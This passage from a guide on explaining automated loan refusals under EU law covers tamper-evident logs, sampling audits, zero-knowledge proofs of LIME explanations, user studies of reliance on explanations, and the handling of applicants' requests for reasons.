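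The bank can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to each record before hashing it. Each record needs a different salt, which the bank must keep secret because anyone who has it can start guessing again. The salted hash is a commitment, a short value that binds the bank to the record without revealing it. The bank sends the applicant the salt for her record with her letter so that she can check her inclusion proof.

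Salts also make it easier to combine a permanent log with a duty to erase. If the chain covered the personal data directly, erasing one customer's file would leave a gap that nobody could verify. The bank should therefore put only the salted hashes in the log and keep the data in a separate database. When the retention period ends, it deletes the data and every copy of the salt, and the rest of the log can still be verified. *Mandato* uses such commitments for sensitive values to reduce personal data in the log. The remaining hash may still legally count as personal data, especially if a case number beside it can be traced to the applicant.

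Each field needs its own retention period. The model, the cut-off and a fictional comparison applicant contain no facts about customers, so the bank can keep them for as long as anyone might dispute a letter based on them. Comparison data about real customers need a deletion date. Deleting the applicant's input early protects her privacy but prevents the bank from replaying her decision. A request for erasure does not oblige the bank to delete what another law requires it to keep. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard, covers retention, log protection and privacy.

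### Auditing a sample

An auditor cannot replay a million decisions, but a random sample can reveal a good deal. If a share p of the records is wrong and she draws n of them, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the records are wrong and she draws 300, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If only one record in 1,000 is wrong, she has a 26 percent chance of finding an error with 300 replays and would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

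The calculation assumes that replay detects every error. If it detects only half of them, the chance for 300 records falls from 95 to 78 percent, and it may detect none. If the bank's software falsely gives a late payment as the reason for every refusal, replay will reproduce that reason. The auditor therefore also has to test the claims in the letters by querying the model, and compare the facts on file with payslips and credit reports.

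The bank should have its log's root timestamped before the auditor draws the sample, and supply an inclusion proof with each record. Otherwise staff could correct the 300 sampled records before handing them over. If the auditor then finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the records in the log contain errors her checks would recognise. In a log of one million records, almost 10,000 could still contain such errors.

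### ExpProof: proving an explanation without showing the model

Replay requires an auditor who has access to the model. ExpProof, a system from Yadav and colleagues, lets the applicant check how the bank calculated a LIME explanation while the bank keeps the model's weights secret. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about the private inputs.

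Before it receives any applications, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a random number. The structure of the model is public, and so are the LIME settings. When the applicant sends her file, the bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof. Her software checks the proof against the commitments and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, she knows that:

- the decision came from the committed model;
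- LIME's random variations of her file came from the bank's committed number combined with a second, public number;
- the same committed model labelled every variation;
- the linear model fits those labels almost as well as possible;
- the reasons she received are the ones with the largest coefficients.

The second number keeps the bank from drawing new variations until it gets reasons it likes. This works only if the bank does not choose that number as well.

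Proof software is slow and works only with whole numbers, so Yadav and colleagues had to adapt LIME. They looked up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. They also rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1 percent. A bank would have to use the rounded model for its real decisions too, because the proof covers only that model.

Finding the best linear model inside the proof would take too long, so the bank fits a model beforehand and proves only that it is close enough to the best. For this kind of fitting problem, there is a quick way to calculate a score that no linear model can beat. For example, if the bank's model scores 0.130 (lower is better) and no linear model can score below 0.128, the bank's model is within 0.002 of the best. Yadav and colleagues want the customer or a regulator to set the permitted gap, because a bank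 that set its own could make it so wide that almost any explanation would pass.

The team measured how often the linear model and the original model gave the same answer near a person's file. Its four variants of LIME did about equally well. The team considers the most practical variant to be the one that draws variations from a bell curve and gives them all equal weight. BorderLIME, the version for applicants far from the decision boundary, requires many more proven runs of the model because it moves away from the file in several random directions until the decision changes.

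The experiments used three public data sets, one on incomes (14 features) and two on credit (20 and 23 features). The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 variations, and the results are averages over 50 people. The experiments ran on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory.

| Model and method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
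|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The figures for the neural networks are for the recommended variant. The slowest of the four took about 1.5 minutes with standard LIME.

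The applicant could check such a proof on a phone. For the small network, the bank would need about 20 hours of server time to generate proofs for 1,000 letters with LIME, and 81 hours with BorderLIME. That is practical for important decisions, but many scoring models have hundreds of trees, and these experiments do not show how long proofs for them would take.

ExpProof also assumes that the bank trained its model honestly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a discriminatory model to produce harmless-looking LIME explanations, commit to it, and issue a valid proof with every letter. A valid proof also doesn't show that LIME's linear model is faithful to the bank's model, since the best available linear fit can still be poor. And if the applicant's file mistakenly includes another customer's debt, the bank can still issue a valid proof for an explanation based on that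 error.

### Later proofs and trusted hardware

Most later systems do not prove the explanation of a single decision. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing proofs by whether they cover a model's output, its training, or some property of its training, and has no class for explanations. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values, but these measure how much each training record is worth to the buyer of a data set, not how much the applicant's debt affected the decision about her.

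Proofs of training could fill part of the gap ExpProof leaves. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) defines them as proofs that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed data set. Such a proof could rule out a hidden training goal that rewards harmless-looking explanations, but the data could still be biased. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops verifiable training for XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, so its method is closer to what a bank might use.

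*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models, but the name can be misleading. The developer proves that the committed model reaches a claimed result on public test texts. This does not establish how the developer trained the model, so it would not expose a hidden goal.

Language models are still too large for routine proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took around 15 minutes to prove one output of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 300 outputs for one LIME explanation one after another would take 75 hours. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its method to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but describes the work as computationally intensive. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of model outputs as still requiring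 research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such a product.

Trusted hardware is a more practical option for large models. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where programs run in encrypted memory that the computer's owner cannot access. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor and a model's provider load the model, the test program and the test data into such an environment, run the tests and publish the signed results. The prototype worked with Llama 3.1, a language model. The same approach could cover explanations if the bank ran its scoring model and explanation software together in the protected area.

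The bank would then avoid the slow work of creating a proof, but everyone else would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks into the protected area. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs mathematically stronger but computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

The invented bank doesn't need proofs or trusted hardware. Its formula is small enough for an auditor to inspect in confidence, so complete records, salted hashes, timestamps and regular replays are a better use of its money. Proofs or trusted hardware become worthwhile when a supplier refuses to show its model even to an auditor.

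| Technique | What a successful check establishes | What may still be wrong with the applicant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The archived model and software reproduce the recorded score and reasons | The method gives false reasons every time |
| Chained, signed and timestamped log | Nobody has changed the record since the timestamp | The record was false when the bank made it |
| Inclusion proof | Her record is in the log with this root | The bank keeps another log with a different root |
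| Audit of 300 random records | Errors that the auditor can recognise probably affect fewer than 1 percent of records | Hers is one of the exceptions |
| ExpProof | The bank ran the agreed LIME calculation on the committed model and her file | The explanation is unfaithful, the model is discriminatory or the file is wrong |
| Proof of correct training | The developer followed the stated training procedure on the committed data | The data are biased |
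| Trusted hardware | The attested program ran in the protected area, if the hardware is sound | The program is faulty or its inputs are wrong |

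## Testing explanations with the people who use them

An explanation can pass every technical test and still mislead its reader. Suppose the invented bank writes to the refused applicant, "Your low income and high debt were together sufficient for this refusal." This is true, and the bank can prove that it sent the sentence. But she may conclude that she has to fix both problems, when clearing her debt alone would get her the loan. To find out how people understand the sentence, the bank has to give it to them and see what they decide to do.

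Readers' reports of their own satisfaction are much weaker evidence, as Correll, Havens and Nourani found in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026). The model in their experiment predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam for lawyers and that everyone else would pass. The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

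The experiment shows that people can be more satisfied with an explanation while their judgement gets worse. The third group was the most satisfied, with an average rating of 34.2 against 26.4 in the other two. Its members also agreed with the model more often (82.6 percent against 69.5), and a larger share of their mistakes came from following it (89.3 percent against 75.3). In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully identified the rule. The groups were small, and on three of the four questions about fairness the differences between them could have been due to chance.

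People can also change their minds without feeling better informed. *GLEaN* (2026) tested a way of explaining bias in image generators to the general public. After people saw the explanation, their agreement that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64, but their rating of how informed they felt barely moved, from 3.72 to 3.75. These are self-reports, so they do not show whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

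### What each reader should be able to do

A better measure is whether readers can do what they need the explanation for.

| Reader | Task in the study | Success | Opposite mistake to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Read a refusal letter based on a file that contains another customer's debt | She picks out the wrong debt | She disputes a correct entry |
| Applicant | Choose among several plans after reading the letter | The formula confirms that her plan would get her the loan | She plans to pay bills on time and change nothing else |
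| Loan officer | Accept or reject the model's outputs, some of them wrong | The officer rejects the wrong ones | The officer rejects correct ones too |
| Auditor | Examine a system whose letters always blame a late payment | The auditor finds the fault | The auditor reports a fault in a sound system |

The last column is necessary because an officer who rejects everything catches every error.

Before recruiting anyone, the bank should check that the task leaves room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the most that better use of the available information could achieve:

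potential gain = average result of an ideal decision-maker who sees each file − average result of the best single decision applied to every file

In the example with hospital records, the potential gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the result without the files. But if another customer's debt is mistakenly recorded in the applicant's file and looks exactly like the applicant's own, an officer cannot detect the error from the file, and an explanation calculated from the same file will not help.

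Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the file and the model's output gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. It can help only because real people overlook or misuse some of the information they already have. A calculation therefore cannot show whether the explanation helps, so a study has to compare people who receive it with people who do not.

### Setting up the study

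For the loan officers, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose realistic files.** Use closed cases with the names removed, and include both correct and incorrect outputs. The bank never learns whether people it refused would have repaid, so it should plant factual errors in some files to create wrong outputs with a known answer.
2. **Assign officers to three groups at random.** One group sees only the model's output. The second also sees the real explanation, and the third sees a misleading one that looks the same but names the wrong facts. If the third group accepts as many outputs as the second, the presence of an explanation is probably persuading people more than its content.
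3. **Recruit the real audience.** Officers should test the officers' screen, and people who apply for loans should test the letters. The data team already knows too much.
4. **Fix the measures in advance.** Write down the main outcome, the number of participants and the rules for excluding answers before collecting any. Otherwise the bank could measure ten things and report the one that improved.
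5. **Ask about satisfaction last**, and report it separately from performance.
6. **Tell participants afterwards** which explanations were misleading. No real applicant's case should depend on the experiment.

The same design works for letters to applicants, with an ordinary refusal notice that gives no reasons as the control.

### An invented result

Suppose two groups of officers judge the same 200 outputs, of which 100 are correct and 100 are incorrect. Each group judges each output once, and only the second group sees explanations.

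| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 40 | 55 |
| Incorrect outputs rejected | 60 | 45 |
| Correct responses in total | 140 | 135 |

An officer responds correctly by accepting a correct output or rejecting an incorrect one. The officers with explanations accept 145 outputs instead of 120 and may feel better informed, but they make five more mistakes.

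A fall from 140 to 135 could easily be due to chance. If the judgements are independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 11.6 percentage points to a rise of 6.6. The bank would need about 5,400 judgements in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The rise in accepted errors from 40 to 55 is clearer, with an interval of about 1 to 29 percentage points. Both intervals would usually be wider if each officer judged many files, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

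The total also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that 90 percent of its outputs are correct in daily use and that the officers accept the same shares of correct and wrong outputs as before. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would respond correctly to 780 without explanations and 855 with them, so the explanations now seem to help. At these acceptance rates, explanations raise the total only when the model is right more than 60 percent of the time. But officers who accepted every output would respond correctly to 900 and catch no errors. The bank keeps officers in the process to catch errors, and with explanations they catch 45 of every 100 instead of 60. It should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs separately, and decide how much harm is done by rejecting a correct output and by accepting a wrong one.

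Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this kind, helps to show what changed:

sensitivity = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of incorrect outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity is 1.09 without explanations and 1.16 with them, so the officers' ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones hardly changed. The explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any output, so rewriting the reasons may not help much. The bank could instead test whether officers catch more errors if they record their own view before they see the score.

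### What experiments have found about reliance

Automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act addresses, is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Early experiments gave little evidence that explanations reduce it.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

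In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system than alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. As in the invented result, explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

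Later evidence is similar on average. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions. Cau and Spano (2025) report that explanations can still help under some conditions. In their experiment, explanations of individual predictions increased people's accuracy when the AI was right. This alone is weak evidence of better judgement, because people who simply accept more of the AI's outputs also do better when it is right.

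Their results for wrong predictions are more informative. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition, meaning people who do not particularly enjoy demanding thinking, but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. A bank that reported only the average could miss both effects.

Another option is to let people request help. In *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025), this option and people's personality traits affected several aspects of their decisions more than the type of explanation did. People who requested help were less confident, perhaps because asking lowered their confidence or because less confident people were more likely to ask.

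How much an explanation helps applicants depends on its form. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from a loan experiment in which counterfactuals and interpretable models helped people work out what they could do next, while Shapley explanations only gave them the impression that they could. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications with an AI's help reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features. If the bank chose the form of its letters by such ratings, it might drop the one that best helps applicants plan.

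### Whether explanations help people detect discrimination

The answer seems to depend on how visible the discrimination is. *Explaining Models* (2019) tested four types of explanation with more than 160 online workers and found that different types exposed different problems. Unfairness across a whole model could call for a different type of explanation than unequal treatment in a particular case.

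*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguished direct bias, in which a model uses a protected characteristic such as gender, from proxy bias, in which it uses a feature closely related to one. Explanations helped people detect direct bias but not proxy bias. They also tended to make people agree more with biased outputs of both kinds. Telling people about the bias and the correlation behind it helped with proxy bias. If the invented bank's model used postcodes, for example, an explanation that listed the postcode would reveal little to a reader who did not know which ethnic groups lived there.

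People who notice a suspicious feature may still be unable to correct the model's mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied predictions of people's occupations from short biographies. Explanations changed how fair people thought the model was, and these opinions were related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

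*Discrimination Exposed?*, a 2025 paper by Skirzynski and colleagues, examines how reliable explanations are for detecting discrimination. Günther and colleagues list it among the works that oppose using explanation methods for high-stakes decisions. Correll and colleagues' results support that caution, since even the group with the least information mostly failed to detect a model that used only race and gender. The bank should therefore not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its model is fair.

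### Whether to tailor explanations to the reader

If people respond differently, the bank could give them different explanations, but there is little evidence for doing this by personality or age. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), a large study in which people looked for an AI's classification mistakes, found that very few characteristics were related to how people engaged with explanations, understood them or trusted the AI.

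Khadar, Timma and colleagues checked this in *Explain it Like I'm Me* (2025). They had 149 people predict whether each of eight individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts. The model was about 88 percent accurate overall, but the researchers chose borderline cases and made sure that half of its predictions were wrong. They counted two kinds of inappropriate reliance:

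- **Over-reliance:** the person changes a correct answer to match a wrong prediction.
- **Under-reliance:** the person keeps a wrong answer although the model's prediction is right.

On average, participants changed 34 percent of their answers and relied on the model inappropriately in 22 percent of cases. Demographics, experience and personality predicted little in the standard linear analyses. More flexible analyses showed some patterns. For example, people who knew more about machine learning less often relied on the model inappropriately. These analyses were exploratory and tested many combinations, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

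Nobody in the study saw the predictions without the charts, so the results do not show what the explanations contributed. Khadar and colleagues also admitted only people who answered at least half of a machine learning quiz correctly, which excluded many of the people most likely to struggle with a SHAP chart. The bank would do better to tailor its explanations to the reader's task, with one version for applicants and another for officers, than to guess at readers' personalities.

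### Plain language and translation

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts in law, compliance and technology about explanations under the AI Act. Most wanted explanations to suit their audience, and one considered tools such as SHAP too technical for most end users. Some worried that vague rules would encourage companies to issue superficial explanations just to comply. These are the opinions of a few experts, so the bank still has to test its letters on people with little technical knowledge.

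Shorter explanations are often better. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas slowed readers down and made them less satisfied. The bank can leave out attributions and start with the facts: "We refused your loan because our records show a low income and high debt. Changing either one would have been enough for approval. Please check that both are correct."

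The bank should then ask readers to explain the letter in their own words and answer questions such as "Would you get the loan if you cleared your debt but your income stayed the same?" Asking "Did you understand the letter?" is less useful, because the applicant who wrongly believes she must fix both problems would say yes. If several people make the same mistake, the bank should rewrite the sentence that caused it and test the new version on new readers, since the first group now knows what to look for.

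Translation can reintroduce a mistake that the bank has already fixed. A translator might turn "changing either one would have been enough" into "changing both would have been enough". The sentence is still true, but it no longer tells readers that one change would have been enough. A second person can catch this by translating the letter back, although a fluent back-translation may hide awkward wording in the translated letter. The bank should therefore put the same questions to native speakers of each language and compare their answers with those of people who read the original. It should also test the letter with people who use screen readers, and by telephone with those who cannot read it. If people do clearly worse with one version, the bank should correct that version before sending it out, even if the average across all versions meets its pass mark.

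## Assigning responsibility and answering a request

A well-tested letter is no use to the applicant if nobody at the bank is responsible for sending it. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), which refers to several empirical studies, reports that companies often leave requests for information unanswered or answer them unlawfully. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote two manuals with this title for the Austrian social affairs ministry, one for companies and one for consumers. The bank should decide who does what before the first request arrives.

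### Dividing the work

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the instructions and the deployer responsible for the explanation to the applicant, but it does not specify who chooses the explanation method. The bank should choose it, because the bank writes the letters and sets the cut-off.

| Task | Software company (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Describes which methods suit the model, and their settings | Chooses the method that answers the applicant's question |
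| Instructions and tests | Supplies both, including known weaknesses | Repeats the main tests with its own customers and cut-off |
| Records | Keeps model versions, training data and test reports | Keeps inputs, the cut-off, officers' notes and letters |
| Human part | Builds a screen on which officers can understand and override the score | Explains what the officer did |
| Errors | Repairs the model and its software | Corrects files, decisions and letters, and reports faults in the model |

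A bank that builds its own model has both roles, and should have someone other than the model's developers test the explanations.

If a credit agency calculates the score with its own AI system, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center thinks the applicant can probably demand an explanation of the score from the agency. She can find out which agency it was by asking the bank under the GDPR. The bank still has to explain its own part in the decision, such as the cut-off and the officer's check.

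The bank should ask for the provider's test reports and not rely on the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act. Under Article 43(2), the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance without an outside body, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

If the software company hosts the model or keeps it secret, the contract should give the bank:

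- the right to run altered files through the live model;
- the inputs, scores and raw explanation results for every case, stored in the bank's own archive;
- notice of any change to the model or the explanation software, with enough time to repeat the tests;
- access to old versions for as long as customers can complain, even if the contract ends or the company fails;
- answers to questions about individual cases within, say, five working days;
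- permission to show confidential details to auditors, data protection authorities and courts.

Without the first of these rights, the bank could not check even a simple explanation such as "without the high debt you would have got the loan". A bank that cannot get these terms should look for another supplier. Some legal scholars, such as Selbst and Powles, go further and hold that the GDPR rules out using systems that nobody can explain, according to Nannini's review of the debate, *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024).

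### Handling a request

Suppose the refused applicant emails the bank on 10 March, a week after the decision, and asks why it turned her down. She does not have to mention a law. The bank logs the date and must confirm her identity, because the reply will contain her income and debts. It should preferably do this through her existing customer login, and ask for more documents only if it has real doubts about who she is.

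A member of staff then finds the explanation record and works out which rights apply. The GDPR covers the customer if the bank relied heavily on the score. The new Consumer Credit Directive gives her a right to human intervention, which Guillem Izquierdo describes in *Los derechos del consumidor* as the right to get an explanation, express her own point of view and request a review.

It is less clear whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. According to the position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR already provides the explanation. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center considers the question open until the Court of Justice decides it. The institute advises companies to answer under both laws in one letter if the request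 does not say which one it relies on. This is sensible because the applicant needs much the same information under either. If no right applies, the bank should still reply and explain why.

Next, the bank replays the decision. If the archived model does not return 0.70 and the same reasons, the bank should investigate before it repeats those reasons to her.

A successful replay shows only that the software gives the same result again. A second officer, who has the power to grant the loan, should therefore compare the file with the applicant's payslips and credit report. If the high debt belongs to another customer, the officer corrects the file, the score falls to 0.30, and the bank can offer the applicant the loan. The officer should also consider whether the rule makes sense in her case, since her recorded income is €1,995, only €5 below the bank's limit. Suppose the officer considers an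 exception but decides against it because the applicant's employment contract ends in June.

The bank should draft the reply only then, because otherwise it might defend a decision that it is about to reverse. It sends the reply free, by email or through the customer's account because she wrote electronically, and stores the exact text. If she disputes a fact, the bank corrects it or explains why it will not, and reconsiders the loan. It also checks whether the same mistake affected other customers.

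She can complain to the data protection authority or, under Article 85 of the AI Act, to the authority that supervises AI systems. BEUC wants official guidelines to link explanations to complaints, so that consumers first get an explanation and then use it to support a complaint.

The law sets few of the deadlines along the way. The bank's own deadlines in this table are invented.

| Step | Legal deadline | Bank's own deadline |
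|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | None | 2 working days |
| Answer under the GDPR | One month from receipt; two more for complex or numerous requests, if the bank gives its reasons within the first month | 20 days |
| Answer under Article 86 | None | 20 days |
| Refuse to explain | One month under the GDPR, none in the AI Act | 10 days, with reasons |
| Correct a wrong fact | Without undue delay, and normally within a month | 5 working days |
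| Reconsider the loan after a correction | None in the GDPR or the AI Act | 10 working days |

The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center recommends applying the GDPR's one-month limit to Article 86. BEUC asks for a short, fixed deadline for companies to justify any refusal to explain.

### Three replies to the same applicant

The bank could send the invented applicant this letter, with a contact name and telephone number:

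> We refused your loan on 3 March because our records show both a low income and high debt. Your recorded income is €1,995 a month, and we count anything below €2,000 as low. Your recorded debts are €14,000, and we count anything above €10,000 as high. Neither would have led to a refusal on its own. Your late payment made no difference. A computer system calculated a risk score from these facts, and the score largely determined our decision. An officer compared your debts with your credit report before confirming the refusal. After you wrote to us, a second officer, who could have granted the loan, checked your income and debts again. The officer considered an exception because your income is only €5 below our limit, but decided against it because your employment contract ends in June. Either an income of at least €2,000 or debts of €10,000 or less would be enough for approval. We will apply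 this rule to any new application from you until 3 March next year, after checking your documents. Our rules may change after that date. You can tell us if a figure is wrong or if we should consider anything else, and you can complain to us or to the data protection authority.

The letter contains most of what the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center recommends: the applicant's data, the main reasons and their weight, how much the system contributed, what people did, and how to complain. It describes the weight of the reasons in words ("neither would have led to a refusal on its own"), so it does not reveal the formula. The promise about new applications is the bank's choice, since no law requires it.

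A second version might consist of Shapley values, such as "Income 0.20, debt 0.30, late payment 0.10." The numbers are correct for the score, but without the comparison behind them she may blame the late payment or misjudge what a higher income would do. The list also omits the officers and the figures on file, so she could not find out that a debt belongs to someone else. In its manual for consumers, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center says companies should not send pages of formulas without explaining them. The same objection applies to a short list of unexplained numbers.

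A third version might read: "We assessed many aspects of your financial situation with modern technology. Unfortunately, you did not meet our criteria. A member of staff reviewed the result." Every sentence may be true, but the explanation gives her nothing to check, correct or change, and the bank could send the same text to anyone it refuses.

### Fines so far

German authorities have fined companies for not properly explaining automated refusals. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists a €300,000 fine that the Berlin authority imposed on Deutsche Kreditbank in May 2023. The bank had automatically rejected a customer's credit card application despite a good credit history and a high income, and the customer had asked why. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that the Berlin commissioner said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid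 and comprehensible manner".

HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an enforcement summary from Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a €492,000 fine for a financial company that automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit records, then gave inadequate answers when they asked for the reasons. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedure. The authority also fined a trading company €195,000 for repeatedly missing the deadline for answering requests from people who had received its advertising by post.

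All three fines were under the GDPR, and both cases about refusals involved decisions made without human intervention, so the fines are weak evidence of how an authority would treat a letter about a decision that an officer had reviewed. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center notes that the AI Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 86, but a deployer that fails to tell people about the system could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

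### The evidence file

An auditor should be able to see what the bank claims about its explanations and how it tested each claim. The entries below are invented.

| Claim | Stated reasons decided the case | An auditor can reproduce any letter | Officers who see explanations catch errors | Applicants know that one change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Change each stated reason in the live model, for 1,000 letters | Replay 300 random records | Plant 100 errors in ordinary files | 50 recent applicants choose a plan after reading the letter |
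| Result | No false reasons | 300 matches | 45 caught | 46 choose a plan that works |
| Threshold | No false reasons | 300 matches | 60 caught | 45 choose a plan that works |
| Reason for threshold | The test is cheap, and a false reason can cost someone a year | It supports a failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence | Officers caught 60 without explanations | 44 succeeded with the old letter |
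| Known limit | The facts on file may be wrong | Replay repeats any fault in the method | Real errors may be harder to notice | The true success rate could be as low as 81 percent |
| Owner | Head of lending | Head of IT | Head of compliance | Head of customer service |
| Date | 10 January | 14 January | 2 February | 9 February |

The test of the officers failed. The bank should leave the result in the file with a plan and a date for the next test. It should also record when it set each threshold, to show that it did so before seeing the result.

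In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues describe how a company's internal auditors could approach such a file. The auditors first check the design, including whether the system has any way to explain individual cases. Then they test whether the design works in practice, using logs of decisions, human interventions and updates. They could structure their reports using ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Auditors can give limited or reasonable assurance, depending on how much testing they have done, so readers should check which one a report gives.

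If a system already in use has no explanation function, Damen and colleagues, who are consultants at Protiviti, suggest that the auditor may add one, such as LIME or SHAP, to test the system. They expect that auditors would probably need outside experts for this. They acknowledge that doing part of the compliance department's work would make the auditor less independent. Querying the model directly is also a better check on the claims in a letter than a second set of attributions.

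Their example shows why the file should also cover the model's accuracy. They trained a random forest on German credit data, and it was right about 74 percent of 200 test loans. But 38 of the 59 loans it classed as bad were good. A bank that refused those 59 loans could explain every refusal faithfully and still have turned away 38 people who would have repaid.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

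Buscemi and colleagues point out that terms such as "appropriate accuracy" in the AI Act have meaning only in relation to a particular use and its risks. The same is true of measures of explanation quality. The best possible deletion area for the loan applicant is 0.30, so even the correct ranking of her facts would fail a pass mark of 0.25. But if removing one fact lowered another model's score from 0.70 to 0.10, the best possible area would be 0.20, and a ranking that put this fact second would score 0.40.

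Some errors also do more harm than others. If two runs list the same two decisive reasons in a different order, the applicant loses little, and the bank could accept this in half of its letters. A false reason is much worse. At 20,000 refusals a year, an error rate of 1 percent would mislead 200 people. When someone needs a benefit to pay the rent, even a short delay caused by a misleading letter may be unacceptable.

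To set a threshold, the bank should therefore start with the harm an error would do, the number of people it would affect and the chance that someone would correct it in time. If a better result would take little work, as with checking the reasons in each letter, the bank has no good argument for a lower threshold. A published standard could usefully fix the tests, minimum sample sizes and report format, but a single threshold for every model and purpose would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

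### When to retest, withdraw or stop

The amended AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, even if the same deployer continues to use it. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

The bank needs to retest its explanations much more often than that. For example, a cut-off of 0.65 would make the late payment decisive for the refused applicant, so the standard sentence "your late payment made no difference" would be false. The bank should repeat the affected tests after:

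- a change to the model, the cut-off, the coding of the inputs or the comparison data;
- an update to the explanation software, or to a language model that writes the letters;
- new wording or a new translation;
- a clear change in the kinds of people who apply;
- a security incident, a failed replay or several similar complaints;
- a year without any of these.

If a reason is false but the decision was correct, the bank should withdraw the explanation, send the correct reasons to everyone who received it and give them more time to complain. It can keep using the model for other decisions if it can explain those correctly.

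The bank should stop using the system for refusals if no available method gives true reasons, if the live model is not the version it approved, or if tests show unlawful discrimination. It should also stop if the input data are unreliable, since officers cannot correct errors that nobody can see. Officers would then have to decide by hand or with a simpler scorecard, so the bank should prepare and test this fallback in advance. It also needs to name someone who can stop the system without waiting for the department that profits from the loans.

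### Cost and vagueness

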